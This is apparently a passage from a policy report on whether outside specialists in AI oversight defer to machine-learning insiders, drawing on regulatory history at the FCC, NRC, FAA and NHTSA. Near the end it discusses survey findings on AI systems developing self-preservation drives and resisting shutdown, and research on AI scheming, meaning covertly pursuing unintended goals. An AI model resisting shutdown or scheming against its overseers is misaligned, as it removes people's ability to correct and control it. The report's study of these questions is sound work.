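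The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets, changed its procedures. In 2012 its general counsel and chief economist issued joint guidance on how to conduct economic analysis and when to involve economists in writing a rule. According to Ellig and colleagues, the quality of the analysis then improved significantly. But a year before the guidance, a federal appeals court had struck down an SEC rule because of its poor economic analysis, and fear of losing again may have contributed as much to the improvement as the guidance did.

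The best-documented move of economists from one structure to another took place at the FCC, which regulates broadcasting and telecommunications. The agency had about 60 economists, roughly 600 lawyers and roughly 300 engineers. Most of the economists worked in bureaus under lawyers. Each large bureau had a chief economist, but its other economists did not report to that person. In December 2018 the FCC moved nearly all its economists into a new Office of Economics and Analytics, mostly under managers with doctorates in economics.

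The new office also gained formal powers. It had to prepare a benefit-cost analysis of every rule with an annual economic effect of $100 million or more, and to review everything the commissioners voted on. In a cover memo, the office told them whether a proposal raised significant economic issues and whether it thought the draft dealt with them properly. At first it reviewed even routine items, such as fines for the owners of unlit radio towers, but the office and the bureaus later agreed on a quicker procedure for these. The review rule was broad because staff in other professions were sometimes surprised to learn that their work involved economics. Similarly, a machine-learning engineer may be unable to tell which test results a toxicologist would want to see.

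One FCC economist said in 2019 that the job had once been to support the chairman's policies, and added, "Now I'm much freer to speak my own mind." That is good evidence that the work felt different. Ellig and colleagues do not measure whether the FCC's decisions improved, and they call the new office "a bet" on future benefits.

The FCC economists' most celebrated success came long before the 2018 reform. In a 1985 working paper, two of them explained how the government could auction radio frequencies instead of awarding them through hearings or lotteries. Congress first authorised such auctions eight years later, in 1993, and they have since raised more than $100 billion. This is one of the clearest examples of a minority profession contributing an idea that its host agency did not have, and the economists produced it without a separate economics office like the one created in 2018.

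### Legal backing

The clearest difference among the economists Williams interviewed was whether a specific statute, and not just a presidential order, required their agencies to consider economics. Those whose agencies had such a statute said they had about as much influence as they wanted. They also made up most of the economists who did not complain of pressure to change their analysis.

Later research by Bull and Ellig (2018) supports this, finding that agencies were more likely to produce good analysis, and to use it, when Congress specified which economic factors mattered and let courts review the work. According to the summary on the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Jerry Ellig* page, Carrigan, Ellig and Xie found that rules with better analyses were less likely to lose in court, but only if the agency explained how it had used the analysis. On this evidence, a body would get little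 legal benefit from commissioning an outsider's report if it never explained how it had used the report.

The law can also keep a profession out of a decision. The Clean Air Act forbids the Environmental Protection Agency to consider costs when it sets its main air quality standards. The agency's economists still estimated the costs because a presidential order required it, but nobody could use their estimates to set the standards, and moving the economists to another office or manager would not have changed that.

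OMB also protected economists. Its reviewers, who were economists or policy analysts from outside the agency, read the work and could challenge bad economics that managers had imposed. The economists Williams interviewed thought that without OMB or a statute, their analysis would have had very little chance of affecting policy. An aviation specialist in an AI institute normally has no such ally, so the American record may understate how easily the profession running an agency can ignore a recruit.

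### How far the researchers' own views colour the evidence

Much of this research comes from people who want more economics in government. The Mercatus Center, which says it is a source of "market-oriented ideas", published both of Williams's papers and those by Shapiro and Stanley and by Bull and Ellig. Its staff also produced the scores that Shapiro and Stanley used. Ellig worked there before becoming the FCC's chief economist in 2017, while the agency was planning its new economics office. That office then published his study with Konieczny, which the trade journalist John Eggerton covered in *FCC Economics Office's First Conclusion: Office is Justified*. Konieczny had been an intern at the FCC, according to the Benton Institute's *The Organization of Economists in Regulatory Agencies*.

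These sympathies matter most for the studies' claims about quality. An analysis scores higher if it follows the government's guidance on benefit-cost analysis, regardless of whether the costs and benefits it predicted came true. The method itself is also in dispute. Shrader and Mechanik (2026), writing for the Brookings Institution, quote a 1999 remark that benefit-cost analysis had never had a worse reputation among American academics or been more popular among government agencies. A reader who rejects the method would take the statistical result to mean that economists do more orthodox economics when other economists supervise them. That is still useful, but it doesn't establish that the regulations were better.

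The accounts of pressure are harder to dismiss. Williams's seafood story reflects badly on him, since he put figures he did not believe into an official document. Wright supported a separate bureau but still reported that it did not fully protect its staff. The environmental analysts in Shapiro's interviews described the same trade-off between independence and early involvement, though their profession often wants more regulation where economists want less. The direction of the pressure probably depends on what the host wants. Managers in Williams's agencies wanted to issue rules, while managers in an AI company may want to release a model.

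### Biologists in the Forest Service

Environmental specialists entered government through a different law. The National Environmental Policy Act, which took effect in 1970, requires federal agencies to disclose the likely environmental effects of major projects. It also requires them to take a "systematic, interdisciplinary approach" (Stern and Predmore 2012, *The importance of team functioning*). At the Forest Service, which manages the national forests, teams of biologists, ecologists, recreation specialists and others do this work.

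The Forest Service was a hard test of the idea because foresters had long dominated it and it was proud of its record. *Legislative Confrontation of Groupthink in US Natural Resource Agencies* (Kennedy, 1988) used it as an example of an organisation so successful and cohesive that it could come to dismiss its critics as uninformed or biased.

The law did change who took part. *Forest Service interdisciplinary teams* reports a 2008 survey of the people who led the environmental reviews of 106 recreation projects. Their teams were large and drew on a broad range of disciplines. Roth and Harmon's official history, *The Forest Service in the Environmental Era*, describes how ecologists and wildlife biologists became more prominent and foresters became less dominant.

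It is less clear whether the specialists changed the decisions. The lawyer Ackerman writes that the law's first 20 years coincided with the most significant period of change in the Forest Service since its founding, and believes the law accelerated that change. But Ackerman adds that many of the same forces produced both the law and the change, and that the new way of making decisions was complex, slow and expensive. The law applied to the whole service at once, so there were no forests without interdisciplinary teams for comparison.

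Some observers thought that hiring more women, members of minorities and people who were not foresters had widened the service's range of ideas. Sceptics replied that the service moulded its recruits into a shared identity much as it always had, so a biologist who stayed long enough might come to think like a forester. This deference would develop more slowly than the kind Williams described and be harder to notice, because the biologist would sincerely hold the agency's view.

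Serge Taylor studied environmental reviews at the Forest Service and the Army Corps of Engineers in the 1980s. As Shapiro and Stanley recount, he wanted analysts to be close enough to the agency to influence it but not so close that it co-opted them. The environmental specialists at least had outside help from courts, which enforced the law, and from local groups, which pressed the Forest Service to protect scenery and recreation. If a forest manager wanted to ignore a biologist's warning, the biologist could point out that someone might sue.

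## What happened when other industries hired outside safety specialists?

Economists in a safety agency usually leave it to engineers to judge whether the technology is safe. Human factors specialists, who study how people work with machines, also judge safety, so they can contradict the engineers directly. The American nuclear and aviation regulators both employ such specialists, many of them psychologists, alongside far more engineers. Official reviews of the two agencies describe how many specialists they have and what powers those specialists hold, details that AI oversight bodies rarely publish about their own recruits.

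### Nuclear power after Three Mile Island

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania, partly melted down after its operators misunderstood what was happening inside it. According to the National Academies' *Introduction* to a 1988 review of the field, investigators blamed inadequate training, a control room poorly designed for the people using it, questionable emergency procedures and a lack of instruments for monitoring the plant's basic condition.

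The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects American reactors, then started its first human factors programme. It created a Division of Human Factors Safety in the office that regulates reactors and a Human Factors Branch in its research office (Travers, 1998, *NRC Human Performance Plan*). The division dealt with control rooms, procedures, staffing, operator training and licensing, and how companies managed their plants.

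The programme had authority at first. Its staff helped write guidance on control room design, emergency procedures and displays that summarise a reactor's condition. The commission required plants to review their control rooms and correct the faults. Concerns about human performance also led to binding rules on training, simulators and the minimum number of licensed operators.

In the transcript of the NRC's *Briefing on NAS Human Factor Recommendations* (1988), Neville Moray, who chaired the 1988 review, told the commissioners that this work had significantly improved control rooms. But his panel wrote in the review's third chapter, *Research Methodology and Management* (National Academies), that in many areas nobody had assessed what the changes in the plants had achieved. The specialists clearly changed the plants, but the evidence that they made them safer is expert opinion.

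In 1985 the commission ended its human factors research. Brian Sheron, a research manager there, later told an advisory committee that he understood the reason to be budget cuts, and that one part, human reliability assessment, had survived (NRC, *Human Factors Subcommittee* transcript, 1988). In human reliability assessment, analysts estimate the chance that an operator will make a particular mistake so that engineers can include it in their calculations of accident risk. David Ward, a committee member, remarked that this was really risk assessment research, "there to service the risk assessment".

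When money was short, the commission kept the research that fitted the engineers' method and dropped most of the rest. It could do this without overruling any psychologist. If the profession they join decides which questions get funding, recruits can keep their own judgement and still lose the chance to use it.

The commission restarted the research in April 1987, after an outside review recommended more of it. By then some of the original specialists had moved to other offices and others had left the agency. In March 1988 the office that regulated the country's roughly 100 reactors had about nine human factors professionals left.

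### What the 1988 reviewers found

The commission had asked the National Research Council, part of the National Academies, what human factors research it should do next. The council appointed 14 unpaid experts from engineering, psychology, management and other fields. Their first recommendation was that the commission make a firm, public commitment to this research.

Moray explained why quietly restarting the programme would not be enough. The commission had employed some very good people, who were now "scattered to the winds of other careers". Anyone good enough to replace them would have seen the first programme close and would want to know that the next one would last. Several consulting firms had told him they would probably not bid for the commission's work again. If the regulator did not take human factors seriously, many plant owners would see no need to either. He said he would rather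 have a small programme that continued for years than a large one that soon ended.

Contractors did most of the human factors research, and the commission's remaining specialists had largely become managers of it. There were too few of them to do even that properly. The commission had sponsored about 125 human factors reports since 1979 but had no index of them, and the panel obtained a full list only after considerable work by the staff. Moray had tried to read almost all the reports published since 1980 and found "strange contents" in some, which he blamed on staffing levels that left nobody enough time to check them.

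The panel also objected to how the commission organised the work. It wanted someone experienced and qualified in the field to lead human factors research, at the level of branch head or above. It also thought human reliability research should be one part of a wider human factors programme, rather than the wider programme being managed as a branch of reliability research. This structure matters because it determines who chooses the research questions. If a risk engineer runs the programme, its staff will mostly supply numbers for risk engineers.

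The panel thought the industry and the commission had learned only part of the lesson of Three Mile Island. They had improved control rooms, training and procedures, but had come "to apply purely technical solutions to human problems", as one might expect of people with a strong engineering culture. They had paid much less attention to maintenance crews and managers, although Moray described Three Mile Island as partly a maintenance accident.

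Shift work is one example of what the engineers didn't know. One of the commission's own reports had found that nuclear plants used so many different shift patterns that it was, in Moray's words, "almost as if people had chosen one from every conceivable pattern". Researchers already knew a good deal about which schedules tire people, but the engineers had never come across this work because few of them had studied human factors at university. A recruit from that field could have improved the schedules by passing on what was already common knowledge there.

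Moray also advised the commissioners on AI, which companies were about to offer to power plants to help with decisions. He told them to leave AI research to others and study how to evaluate the products. Privately, he considered AI "one of the blackest of black holes of funding", an opinion that has held up less well than his advice.

A panel that includes human factors specialists will tend to recommend more human factors research, and this one had no measurements of how much danger the neglect had caused. Its factual complaints are harder to dismiss, and Sheron called the report well written and very constructive. The commission's 1989 research plan adopted every topic the panel recommended except research on the regulatory environment, which would have covered the commission's own effect on safety. Travers gives no reason for leaving it out.

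### The demand for numbers

The commission also paid social scientists to study how companies ran their plants. Wellock, the commission's official historian, concludes in *Social Scientists in an Adversarial Environment* (2021) that perhaps no other nuclear regulator has been so supportive of research on organisations and reactor safety, or so cautious about applying the results.

After the 1988 review, the commission hired behavioural scientists at Brookhaven National Laboratory to find features of an organisation that inspectors could observe and measure. The scientists identified more than 20, in areas such as communications and decision making, and recommended measuring them with surveys, checklists and structured interviews. The commission hoped to turn the results into numbers for its risk calculations.

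*Organizational factors and nuclear power plant safety* (2022), a blog post that quotes Wellock at length, gives several reasons why the effort failed. Assessing a plant this way was expensive and intrusive, and plant owners fought it. The researchers also struggled to correlate the features they measured with the plants' safety records. The commission gave up the research in the mid-1990s and later adopted an oversight system based on numerical indicators of plant performance.

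The engineers' attitude was also an obstacle. Valerie Barnes, a research psychologist on the commission's staff, recalled that her engineering colleagues took her for a therapist. They dismissed her methods as "fluffy" and of little use to a regulator because the methods did not produce the kind of figures engineers work with.

The blog post argues that this was the wrong standard, since sociologists have valid methods that do not involve measurement. That is true, but a regulator also has to defend its demands to the companies that must pay for them. A plant owner can reasonably ask why inspectors should criticise its management when nobody has shown that the supposed faults lead to accidents.

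But serious incidents are so rare that the missing correlation is only weak evidence that management doesn't matter. Suppose, with invented figures, that 50 well-managed plants each have a 1 per cent chance of a serious incident every year, and 50 badly managed plants each have a 3 per cent chance. Over five years, the first group would have about 2.5 incidents on average and the second about 7.5. A standard test would miss this difference more often than not, even though bad management tripled the risk. If an AI oversight body asks a sociologist to prove that a developer's culture predicts disasters, the sociologist will have even fewer incidents to work with.

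The demand for numbers returned in 1998, when the commission's advisers on reactor safety reviewed a new human factors plan. They objected that the plan only listed activities and was not based on a calculation of risk. The staff had records of 8,718 human performance problems from reports of plant events since 1992, but they could not tell from these counts how dangerous each kind of problem was, and they had risk calculations for only 12 of the events. Travers, the commission's executive director, promised a more quantitative method of setting priorities. He paid for its development with funds meant for the human factors work, so the specialists had to give up part of their budget to justify their work in the engineers' terms.

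In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that corrosion had eaten deep into the lid of the reactor vessel, which brought the plant close to a serious loss of coolant. The commission then added some of what it had learned from the abandoned research to its oversight programme. According to the blog post, the commission imposed stricter management requirements only on Davis-Besse and still cannot take organisational failures seriously. Wellock is more positive, and thinks the disputed programme became stable only when it properly included experts in safety culture.

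The specialists' current duties give Wellock some support. The NRC's profile of Stephanie Morrow, a psychologist who has worked there since 2011, describes her as leading assessments of safety culture at nuclear plants and their suppliers. Human factors staff still review control room designs, according to *Translating Human Factors Research to Regulatory Guidance in the Nuclear Industry* (2025). The NRC has employed human factors specialists for more than 40 years, but it took a near-accident to revive their work on management.

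### The Boeing 737 MAX

In aviation, the problem was where the specialists worked. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which approves American aircraft designs, certified the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017. One crashed in Indonesia in October 2018 and another in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a false sensor reading had activated MCAS, a flight control function that could push the aircraft's nose down without pilot input.

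The FAA set up the Joint Authorities Technical Review under Christopher Hart, a former chairman of the US board that investigates transport accidents. Its 28 other members came from the FAA, NASA and nine other aviation authorities. The review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) concluded that problems between people and machines were at the core of all recent aviation accidents, yet the FAA had "very few" human factors experts on its certification staff. It gave no exact figure, but recommended that the FAA hire more and consider human factors at every stage of certification.

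The FAA had employed such people for decades. The summary of *Human Factors*, a 1996 report by Congress's auditors at the GAO, describes a Human Factors Division that coordinated the agency's research, consulted the industry and paid for studies by NASA and the Defense Department. The two reviews were 23 years apart and looked at different parts of the agency, so they cannot show how its total staff changed. But they suggest that an agency can have an active research division in a field and still have hardly anyone from that field working on product approvals. An AI institute could likewise publish good work on human behaviour and have few behavioural specialists reviewing new models.

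The gap mattered because the safety of MCAS depended on a prediction about pilots. Boeing assumed, based on FAA guidance, that if the system pushed the nose down by mistake, the pilot would immediately correct it. It therefore judged that repeated false activations were no worse than a single one, because the crew would restore the aircraft's balance each time. Nobody fully assessed the crew's workload when a false sensor reading also set off other cockpit warnings. In the crashes, the pilots did not respond as Boeing had assumed.

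In this case, the company and its regulator shared a bias because both relied on the same optimistic sentence about pilots in the guidance. A second engineer working from that guidance would probably have agreed with the first. Someone who studied how people react to several alarms at once would have had a separate reason to doubt the sentence.

But that person would also have needed to know what MCAS did. Boeing had designed it for high speeds, then extended it to low speeds during flight tests without updating its safety assessment. A specialist who read the assessment would have been judging an earlier version of the system. Boeing also removed the description of MCAS from a draft of the pilots' manual, so the FAA board that decided how much training pilots needed was not fully aware of the system. The rules for modified aircraft added to the problem by requiring a new assessment only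 of the parts that had changed and the parts those changes affected.

The reviewers believed that FAA involvement in certifying MCAS would probably have made the design safer. They reached this view after the crashes, when the flaws were obvious, and did not claim that human factors specialists in particular would have made the difference.

The FAA also asked the joint review team to consider whether the design suited maintenance crews. The team had no maintenance experts, so it declined to give an opinion and recommended a separate study. That is a good model for an AI review panel that lacks, say, a virologist, because the panel could otherwise accept the developer's answer without anyone noticing. The FAA also let reviewers submit recommendations that their colleagues didn't share, so nobody had to soften a view to reach agreement.

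FlightGlobal reported that Steve Dickson, then head of the FAA, promised to review every recommendation and take appropriate action. Progress on some points seems to have been slow. In 2023, GAMA, an aircraft manufacturers' association, was still seeking to open a discussion with regulators about human factors recommendations that its working group had drawn from the 737 MAX reviews (*Boeing 737 MAX Related Reports & Recommendations*). This is GAMA's own account, and it has an interest in what the regulators adopt.

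### Authority, numbers, careers and facts

Written requirements protected the nuclear specialists more than their numbers did. The NRC first published its control room guidelines in 1981, and its staff still use a later edition, according to the agency's *Human Factors* page. The guidelines survived the 1985 cut to research because every new control room still needed a review. Economists in American agencies likewise had the most influence where a statute required their work.

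Aviation had written requirements too, including a rule on designing cockpit equipment around the crew. But the joint review found that the FAA had applied some of the human factors requirements to the 737 MAX only in part or not at all. The certification staff had so few specialists that hardly anyone was responsible for insisting on them.

The FAA was outnumbered in other ways too. Its office for overseeing Boeing had 45 people, including 24 engineers, while the unit inside Boeing that approved work on the FAA's behalf had about 1,500. The FAA office had only two technical staff for each Boeing aircraft programme. The FAA initially let Boeing approve about 40 per cent of the certification plans, and more later. In these conditions, another psychologist in the office would probably have spent most of their time on paperwork.

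The nuclear record is much fuller on careers. The commission brought in a new profession after an accident, closed its research programme within about six years and then had to persuade people to come back. Morrow, a psychologist, has worked there since 2011, so a long career at the commission is now possible, but we can't tell from one profile how common that is. A human factors specialist on one of the AI Security Institute's 24-month appointments might reasonably wonder whether there would be another job in the field afterwards.

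Specialists at both agencies also had trouble getting the facts they needed. In 1988 Moray's panel knew of no expert in human performance on the teams that investigated nuclear incidents, either at the commission or at the industry's own safety institute. Researchers wanted to watch operators in simulators, but plant owners almost always replied that they needed the machines around the clock for training. The researchers ran their experiments in simpler settings instead, which gave the industry an excuse to ignore the results because they did not come from a nuclear plant. Access has improved, and the commission's staff now run their own simulator studies.

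At Boeing, the people who knew most about MCAS had reasons not to talk to the regulator. Employees who approved designs on the FAA's behalf had to try to settle any difficulty inside the company first. They could contact the FAA directly only on narrow technical matters, and had to give their own organisation a summary of the conversation. The joint review also found signs of undue pressure on these employees, and recommended that they be able to speak to FAA experts without fear of punishment.

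An outside recruit to AI oversight is likely to depend on a developer in a similar way. A psychologist studying whether staff notice a model's warning signs must watch them work with real alerts, which only the developer can allow. If the developer refuses, the psychologist can run the experiment on students, but the developer can then object that students may not behave like its engineers.

Both histories probably make the specialists' position look worse than it usually is. The main reviews followed accidents, and there are no international inquiries into aircraft that human factors experts made safer. Both agencies are also American, and Moray said that people in the Canadian and European nuclear industries were sad to see how hostile American companies and their regulators were to each other. A specialist in a less hostile system might have found it easier to get into a plant.

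The nuclear record also suggests that insiders will accept some outside recruits much more easily than others. The commission's engineers readily used psychologists' estimates of error rates but resisted their studies of management. In an AI institute, a nuclear engineer who uses fault trees might settle in faster than a sociologist who uses interviews, because machine-learning specialists are also used to working with numbers. But an institute that hires only the recruits its insiders find easy to understand may end up with several professions that all overlook whatever is hard to measure.

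## Do outside recruits to AI oversight defer to machine-learning specialists?

Recruits who defer to machine-learning specialists report the specialists' opinions instead of their own. The psychologists at the American nuclear regulator, by contrast, could keep their own opinions even when nobody acted on them. Few outside recruits to AI oversight have publicly described disagreeing with their machine-learning colleagues, so the nearest evidence comes from surveys of AI researchers and a few individual careers.

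Recruits may defer because they depend on insiders for facts, because others have spoken before them, or because agreement helps their careers. An oversight body may also hire outsiders who already agree with the insiders.

### Depending on insiders for facts

An outside recruit usually learns what a model did from the people who ran it. If engineers report that a model failed a hacking test, a nuclear specialist can question their conclusions but may not know whether they gave the model enough time or the right tools.

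In *Studying People to Study AI* (2026), Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics and interviewed 17. One interviewee, a manager at a non-profit, said people commonly assume that AI laboratories "have the best scientists, so they know what they're talking about". The manager thought this very problematic because the companies have a commercial interest in making their models look robust.

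Skill in machine learning is also different from knowledge of AI safety. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts, about two thirds of them academics. All of them knew at least a little about machine-learning algorithms, but 63 per cent had at most heard of *instrumental convergence*, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same intermediate goals, such as avoiding being switched off.

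People can accept this idea without knowing its name, and 51 per cent of the experts agreed that drives towards self-preservation and control would emerge in sufficiently advanced AI. Only about a tenth of the people Field contacted replied, so the percentages are rough. Still, when an economist defers to a machine-learning researcher about whether a model might resist being shut down, the researcher may have read no more about the question than the economist has.

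Field suspects that some scepticism about AI risk comes from unfamiliarity with the research. Of the experts with at least a fairly good knowledge of *scalable oversight* (methods for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors), 15 per cent agreed that people can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41 per cent of the rest. But people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about such methods, so the worry may have come first.

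### Following whoever speaks first

Recruits can repeat their colleagues' view even if nobody pressures them. Suppose nine reviewers say in turn whether a model is dangerous, and the two answers are equally likely at the start. Each reviewer has privately run an independent check that is right 70 per cent of the time. They hear one another's verdicts but not the reasons.

The first reviewer reports what her check found. If the second reviewer's check disagrees with hers, the evidence is evenly balanced, and we can assume he reports his own result. Suppose both report "safe" but the third reviewer's check finds the model dangerous. With two checks against one, the model is still 70 per cent likely to be safe, so she should report "safe". The fourth reviewer knows she would have reported this whatever her check found, so he learns nothing from her report and faces the same choice she did. He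 and everyone after him therefore also report "safe", whatever their own checks find. Economists call this an *information cascade*.

The first two reviewers are both wrong in 0.3 × 0.3 = 9 per cent of cases, and the other seven then give the wrong answer too. The first two are both right in 49 per cent of cases. In the other 42 per cent they disagree, and the third and fourth reviewers start again from even odds. The majority of the nine is wrong about 16 per cent of the time, compared with about 10 per cent if all nine had reported their own checks.

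The cascade also makes a unanimous vote misleading. Nine independent reviewers who all agreed would almost certainly be right, but in a cascade a nine-to-nil vote rests on only two checks and is right about 84 per cent of the time.

Agreement between the first two speakers is even less reliable if both are insiders with similar training. If their errors have a correlation of 0.6, they are right only 74 per cent of the time when they agree. A recruit whose own check is right 80 per cent of the time should then trust that check over the insiders' shared view. But a recruit who assumes that the insiders judged independently will think they are right 84 per cent of the time and follow them.

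In practice, reviewers usually explain their verdicts, so later speakers can weigh the evidence themselves. The risk of undue deference is greatest when a recruit cannot follow the explanation and learns only that two experienced engineers think the model is safe.

### Careers and standing

A recruit on a fixed-term contract who hopes to stay in AI will probably need a good reference from an insider. In Bo and colleagues' interviews, several people adapted to the specialists around them. One doctoral student, whose adviser cared mainly about benchmark scores, planned to "shoehorn in the things that I think are important" while making the thesis look like ordinary AI research. A researcher in a highly theoretical group avoided studies with human participants, fearing that colleagues would dismiss such work as "woman" research.

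Like the food-safety economist who published figures he did not believe, neither of them had changed their mind.

The survey suggests that such pressure is not the main obstacle for most people. Bo and colleagues asked participants how much various barriers had affected their research with people, on a scale from 0 to 4. Effects on their careers averaged 0.93, compared with 2.6 for lack of time and 2.3 for lack of funding. These scores may understate the pressure on a reviewer, because contradicting a senior engineer about releasing a model may have worse consequences than choosing an unfashionable research method.

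### Hiring people who already agree

An oversight body that hires from six professions can still get only one opinion if it chooses only people who share the insiders' view of AI. In *What Is AI Safety?*, the philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) point out that a field's boundaries affect who counts as an expert and who takes part in political discussions. They argue that many AI safety researchers say their field covers any harm from AI but in practice concentrate on catastrophes from future systems. The field often treats research on biased algorithms, privacy and misinformation as marginal.

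They also criticise the habit of treating AI safety as a branch of safety engineering. An oversight body could recruit from aviation and nuclear power and still have nobody who studies discrimination or surveillance. Their argument is conceptual, and they did not examine who gets hired. But an advertisement asking for "experience in AI safety" could easily attract economists and biologists who had already adopted the AI safety community's priorities.

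Field's results slightly support this route. He randomly assigned participants to read one of four short passages. Three warned about AI or other technologies, and the fourth was an ordinary news article about AI. Participants' opinions barely changed. If views about AI are this stable, the range of opinion in an oversight body depends a good deal on whom it hires. But a few minutes of reading is a weak test, and several years among persuasive colleagues might change a recruit's mind more.

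### When deference is reasonable

Some deference is sensible. A toxicologist normally has no reason to doubt an engineer's account of which safeguards were active during a test, and the engineer should likewise accept the toxicologist's account of what dose is lethal. Deference becomes a problem when the toxicologist also accepts the engineer's view of whether a recipe for poison would work, or whether a single afternoon of testing was enough, because knowing how to run a model doesn't make someone an authority on either question.

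The reason a recruit changed position also matters. The forecasters who lowered their estimates of biological risk after the 2026 laboratory trial were mostly learning from a new measurement. A recruit who drops an objection because the head of testing sounds confident has learned much less than they did.

Recruits who have kept their own judgement should be able to say what they would have concluded alone and what finding would change their minds. Another sign is whether the machine-learning specialists ever defer to the recruits. If biologists regularly defer to engineers about engineering, but the engineers never defer to them about biology, the panel is probably following rank rather than knowledge.

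Even sensible deference can hide evidence from the panel. The third reviewer in the cascade is right to believe that the model is probably safe, but if she reports only that belief, nobody learns that her own check found a danger.

### Agreement about risks, disagreement about evidence

Bo and colleagues' survey is the most direct evidence on how AI safety specialists regard methods from other fields. They asked participants how useful various methods would be for studying four AI risks, including human extinction and the erosion of human skills. Some methods involved people, such as testing a safeguard with users, while others did not, such as building an automated benchmark.

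The main comparison was between 32 technical researchers and 26 *sociotechnical* researchers, who study AI together with the people and institutions that use it. The sociotechnical researchers rated methods involving people as more useful, by 0.74 points, and this preference was 0.32 points smaller among the technical researchers (β = −0.32, p = .017). If the two groups had the same preference, a difference at least this large would appear less than 2 per cent of the time. The technical researchers also collaborated across disciplines less often than the sociotechnical researchers or governance specialists.

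The gap is modest. Taken at face value, the estimates show that technical researchers still preferred methods involving people for serious, current risks, though less strongly. A psychologist joining a team of engineers can therefore expect lukewarm support for an experiment more often than outright opposition.

Some of the reluctance is well founded. Interviewees from other disciplines also complained that many trials with human participants were badly designed. Cost is another reason. One researcher had to abandon an experiment that would have cost about $300,000, while another estimated that a purely computational paper costs less than $1,000. Other objections seem to come from unfamiliarity. For example, one technical researcher suspected that evidence from interviews is easier to manipulate than numbers.

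The disciplines largely agreed on how severe the four risks were, and the only clear difference in their ratings was that governance researchers thought the risks more imminent. People who agree on severity might still disagree about which study to run next, and whoever controls the budget would settle that disagreement. An oversight body that asked its staff only to score severity could miss this and conclude that its recruits added nothing or were deferring to the machine-learning specialists.

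Part of this agreement probably comes from the choice of participants. Bo and colleagues recruited mainly from the 2026 conference of one association for safe and ethical AI, and most people who attend such a conference already take the risks seriously. Field's sample, drawn mostly from authors at a large machine-learning conference, was more divided. He asked people to rate, from 1 to 5, how much they agreed that catastrophic risks from AI were overstated. Industry professionals averaged 3.57, while the handful of safety researchers, most of whom had been through the same fellowship, averaged 1.57.

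Bo and colleagues did not study deference itself. Their participants were researchers, not overseers, and gave opinions about methods without having to reach a joint decision. Bo and colleagues all have experience of research with people, so they have some stake in its reputation. They argue that the real gap is larger than the one they found because sceptics of such research were less likely to take part. This is plausible but untested.

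The warning about "human-washing" also applies to hiring. The term describes studies that include human participants to look rigorous but aren't designed to answer the research question. An oversight body could do something similar by putting a psychologist's name on a review that the psychologist had no real chance to influence.

### Missy Cummings and the car makers

Mary "Missy" Cummings is one of the few outside recruits whose work for a regulator of AI left a detailed public record. She flew fighters for the US Navy while computers were taking over the controls. In Physics Today's *Q&A* (2026), she recalls that about one person a month died during her three years on the F-18, and that the cause was always a problem between human and machine. She then earned a doctorate in systems engineering and studied how people work with automation.

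In October 2021 news broke that the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates car safety in the United States, had picked Cummings as its senior safety adviser. According to Fortune (2021), she had already criticised Tesla's driver-assistance technology and sat on the board of Veoneer, which supplied car makers. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, called her record "extremely biased against Tesla". Fortune (2023) reported that Cummings later said she was "not anti-Tesla" and objected only to companies introducing new technology irresponsibly.

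More than 35,000 people signed a petition against Missy Cummings's appointment as a safety advisor at NHTSA, according to Tesla North's *NHTSA Removes Safety Advisor ‘Missy’ Cummings from Tesla-Related Matters* (2022). The site also cited a Wall Street Journal report that NHTSA had made her withdraw from all matters involving Tesla. An admiring profile in Autoblog (2023) attributes her withdrawal to pressure from the company. Cummings also received threats and hired personal security.

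Cummings clearly did not defer to the industry, but her known disputes were with a company rather than with NHTSA's own engineers, so her case is weak evidence about deference between colleagues. It does show the drawback of hiring someone with a known opinion, since a company under investigation can fairly ask for an impartial official. The board seat made the complaint more reasonable. However, if published criticism of a company disqualifies a specialist from reviewing it, a regulator will tend to choose people who have never criticised a company.

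Withdrawing from Tesla matters was a large restriction. Since 2021, NHTSA has required car makers to report serious crashes involving driver-assistance systems. By January 2025 Tesla had reported more than 1,600, over four fifths of the total, according to MPR News' *Safety advocates fear Tesla will face less accountability for car crashes* (2025). Tesla has more cars with these systems on the road than its competitors and collects more data from them, so its large share does not show that its cars crash more often.

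Part of Cummings's job was to study these reports, although it is unclear how much of this she did before she had to withdraw. She concluded that drivers who see the car perform well feel falsely secure and stop paying attention. NHTSA later reached a similar view. In late 2023 Tesla agreed to a recall that added safeguards to keep drivers engaged. In April 2024 NHTSA's investigators described a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected of Tesla's Autopilot and what it could do. They had found at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable driver misuse apparently played a part.

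Cummings had left by then, and others at NHTSA had carried out the investigation, so she doesn't deserve credit for the result. The reporting rule probably mattered more than any one adviser. It gave NHTSA's staff a record of crashes they could interpret themselves, and MPR News reports that it helped them build the case for the recall. An AI overseer who receives only a developer's summary of its own tests has no comparable record to interpret.

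This advantage is easy to lose. Donald Trump's transition team recommended ending the crash reports, and Fortune (2025) reports that the government efficiency group Musk was leading cut staff at NHTSA in February 2025.

After leaving NHTSA, Cummings argued in IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks* that agencies should not rely on industry for solutions when AI creates clear safety risks. But she thought outsiders would need more than their original training, because everyone in the discussion needed technical competence in AI. American transport departments, she wrote, had too few people who understood AI well enough to argue with companies. An aviation specialist who learned how models work would depend less on insiders but might also pick up some of their assumptions.

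In the same article, Cummings wrote that large language models could not cope with missing information, and she called people who claimed that machines could outsmart humans "Chicken Littles". Models have since become far more capable than those she described. Her independent judgement was better on the behaviour of drivers, which she had studied for years, than on the future of language models.

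### Dissent at an AI institute and a laboratory

The UK's AI Security Institute has published at least one sharp criticism of research by AI safety specialists. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) examined studies of *scheming*, in which an AI system covertly and strategically pursues goals that its makers did not intend. They argued that many of the methods were not rigorous enough to support strong claims about whether current systems could scheme.

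All 12 authors worked at the institute. Summerfield, its research director, is only partly an outsider because he had worked at DeepMind, but the paper relies on a lesson from psychology. In the 1970s several researchers believed they had taught apes to use human language. The psychologist Herb Terrace hoped to show the same with a chimpanzee named Nim, and began recording every exchange between Nim and his trainers. The recordings showed that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting the signs they wanted to see.

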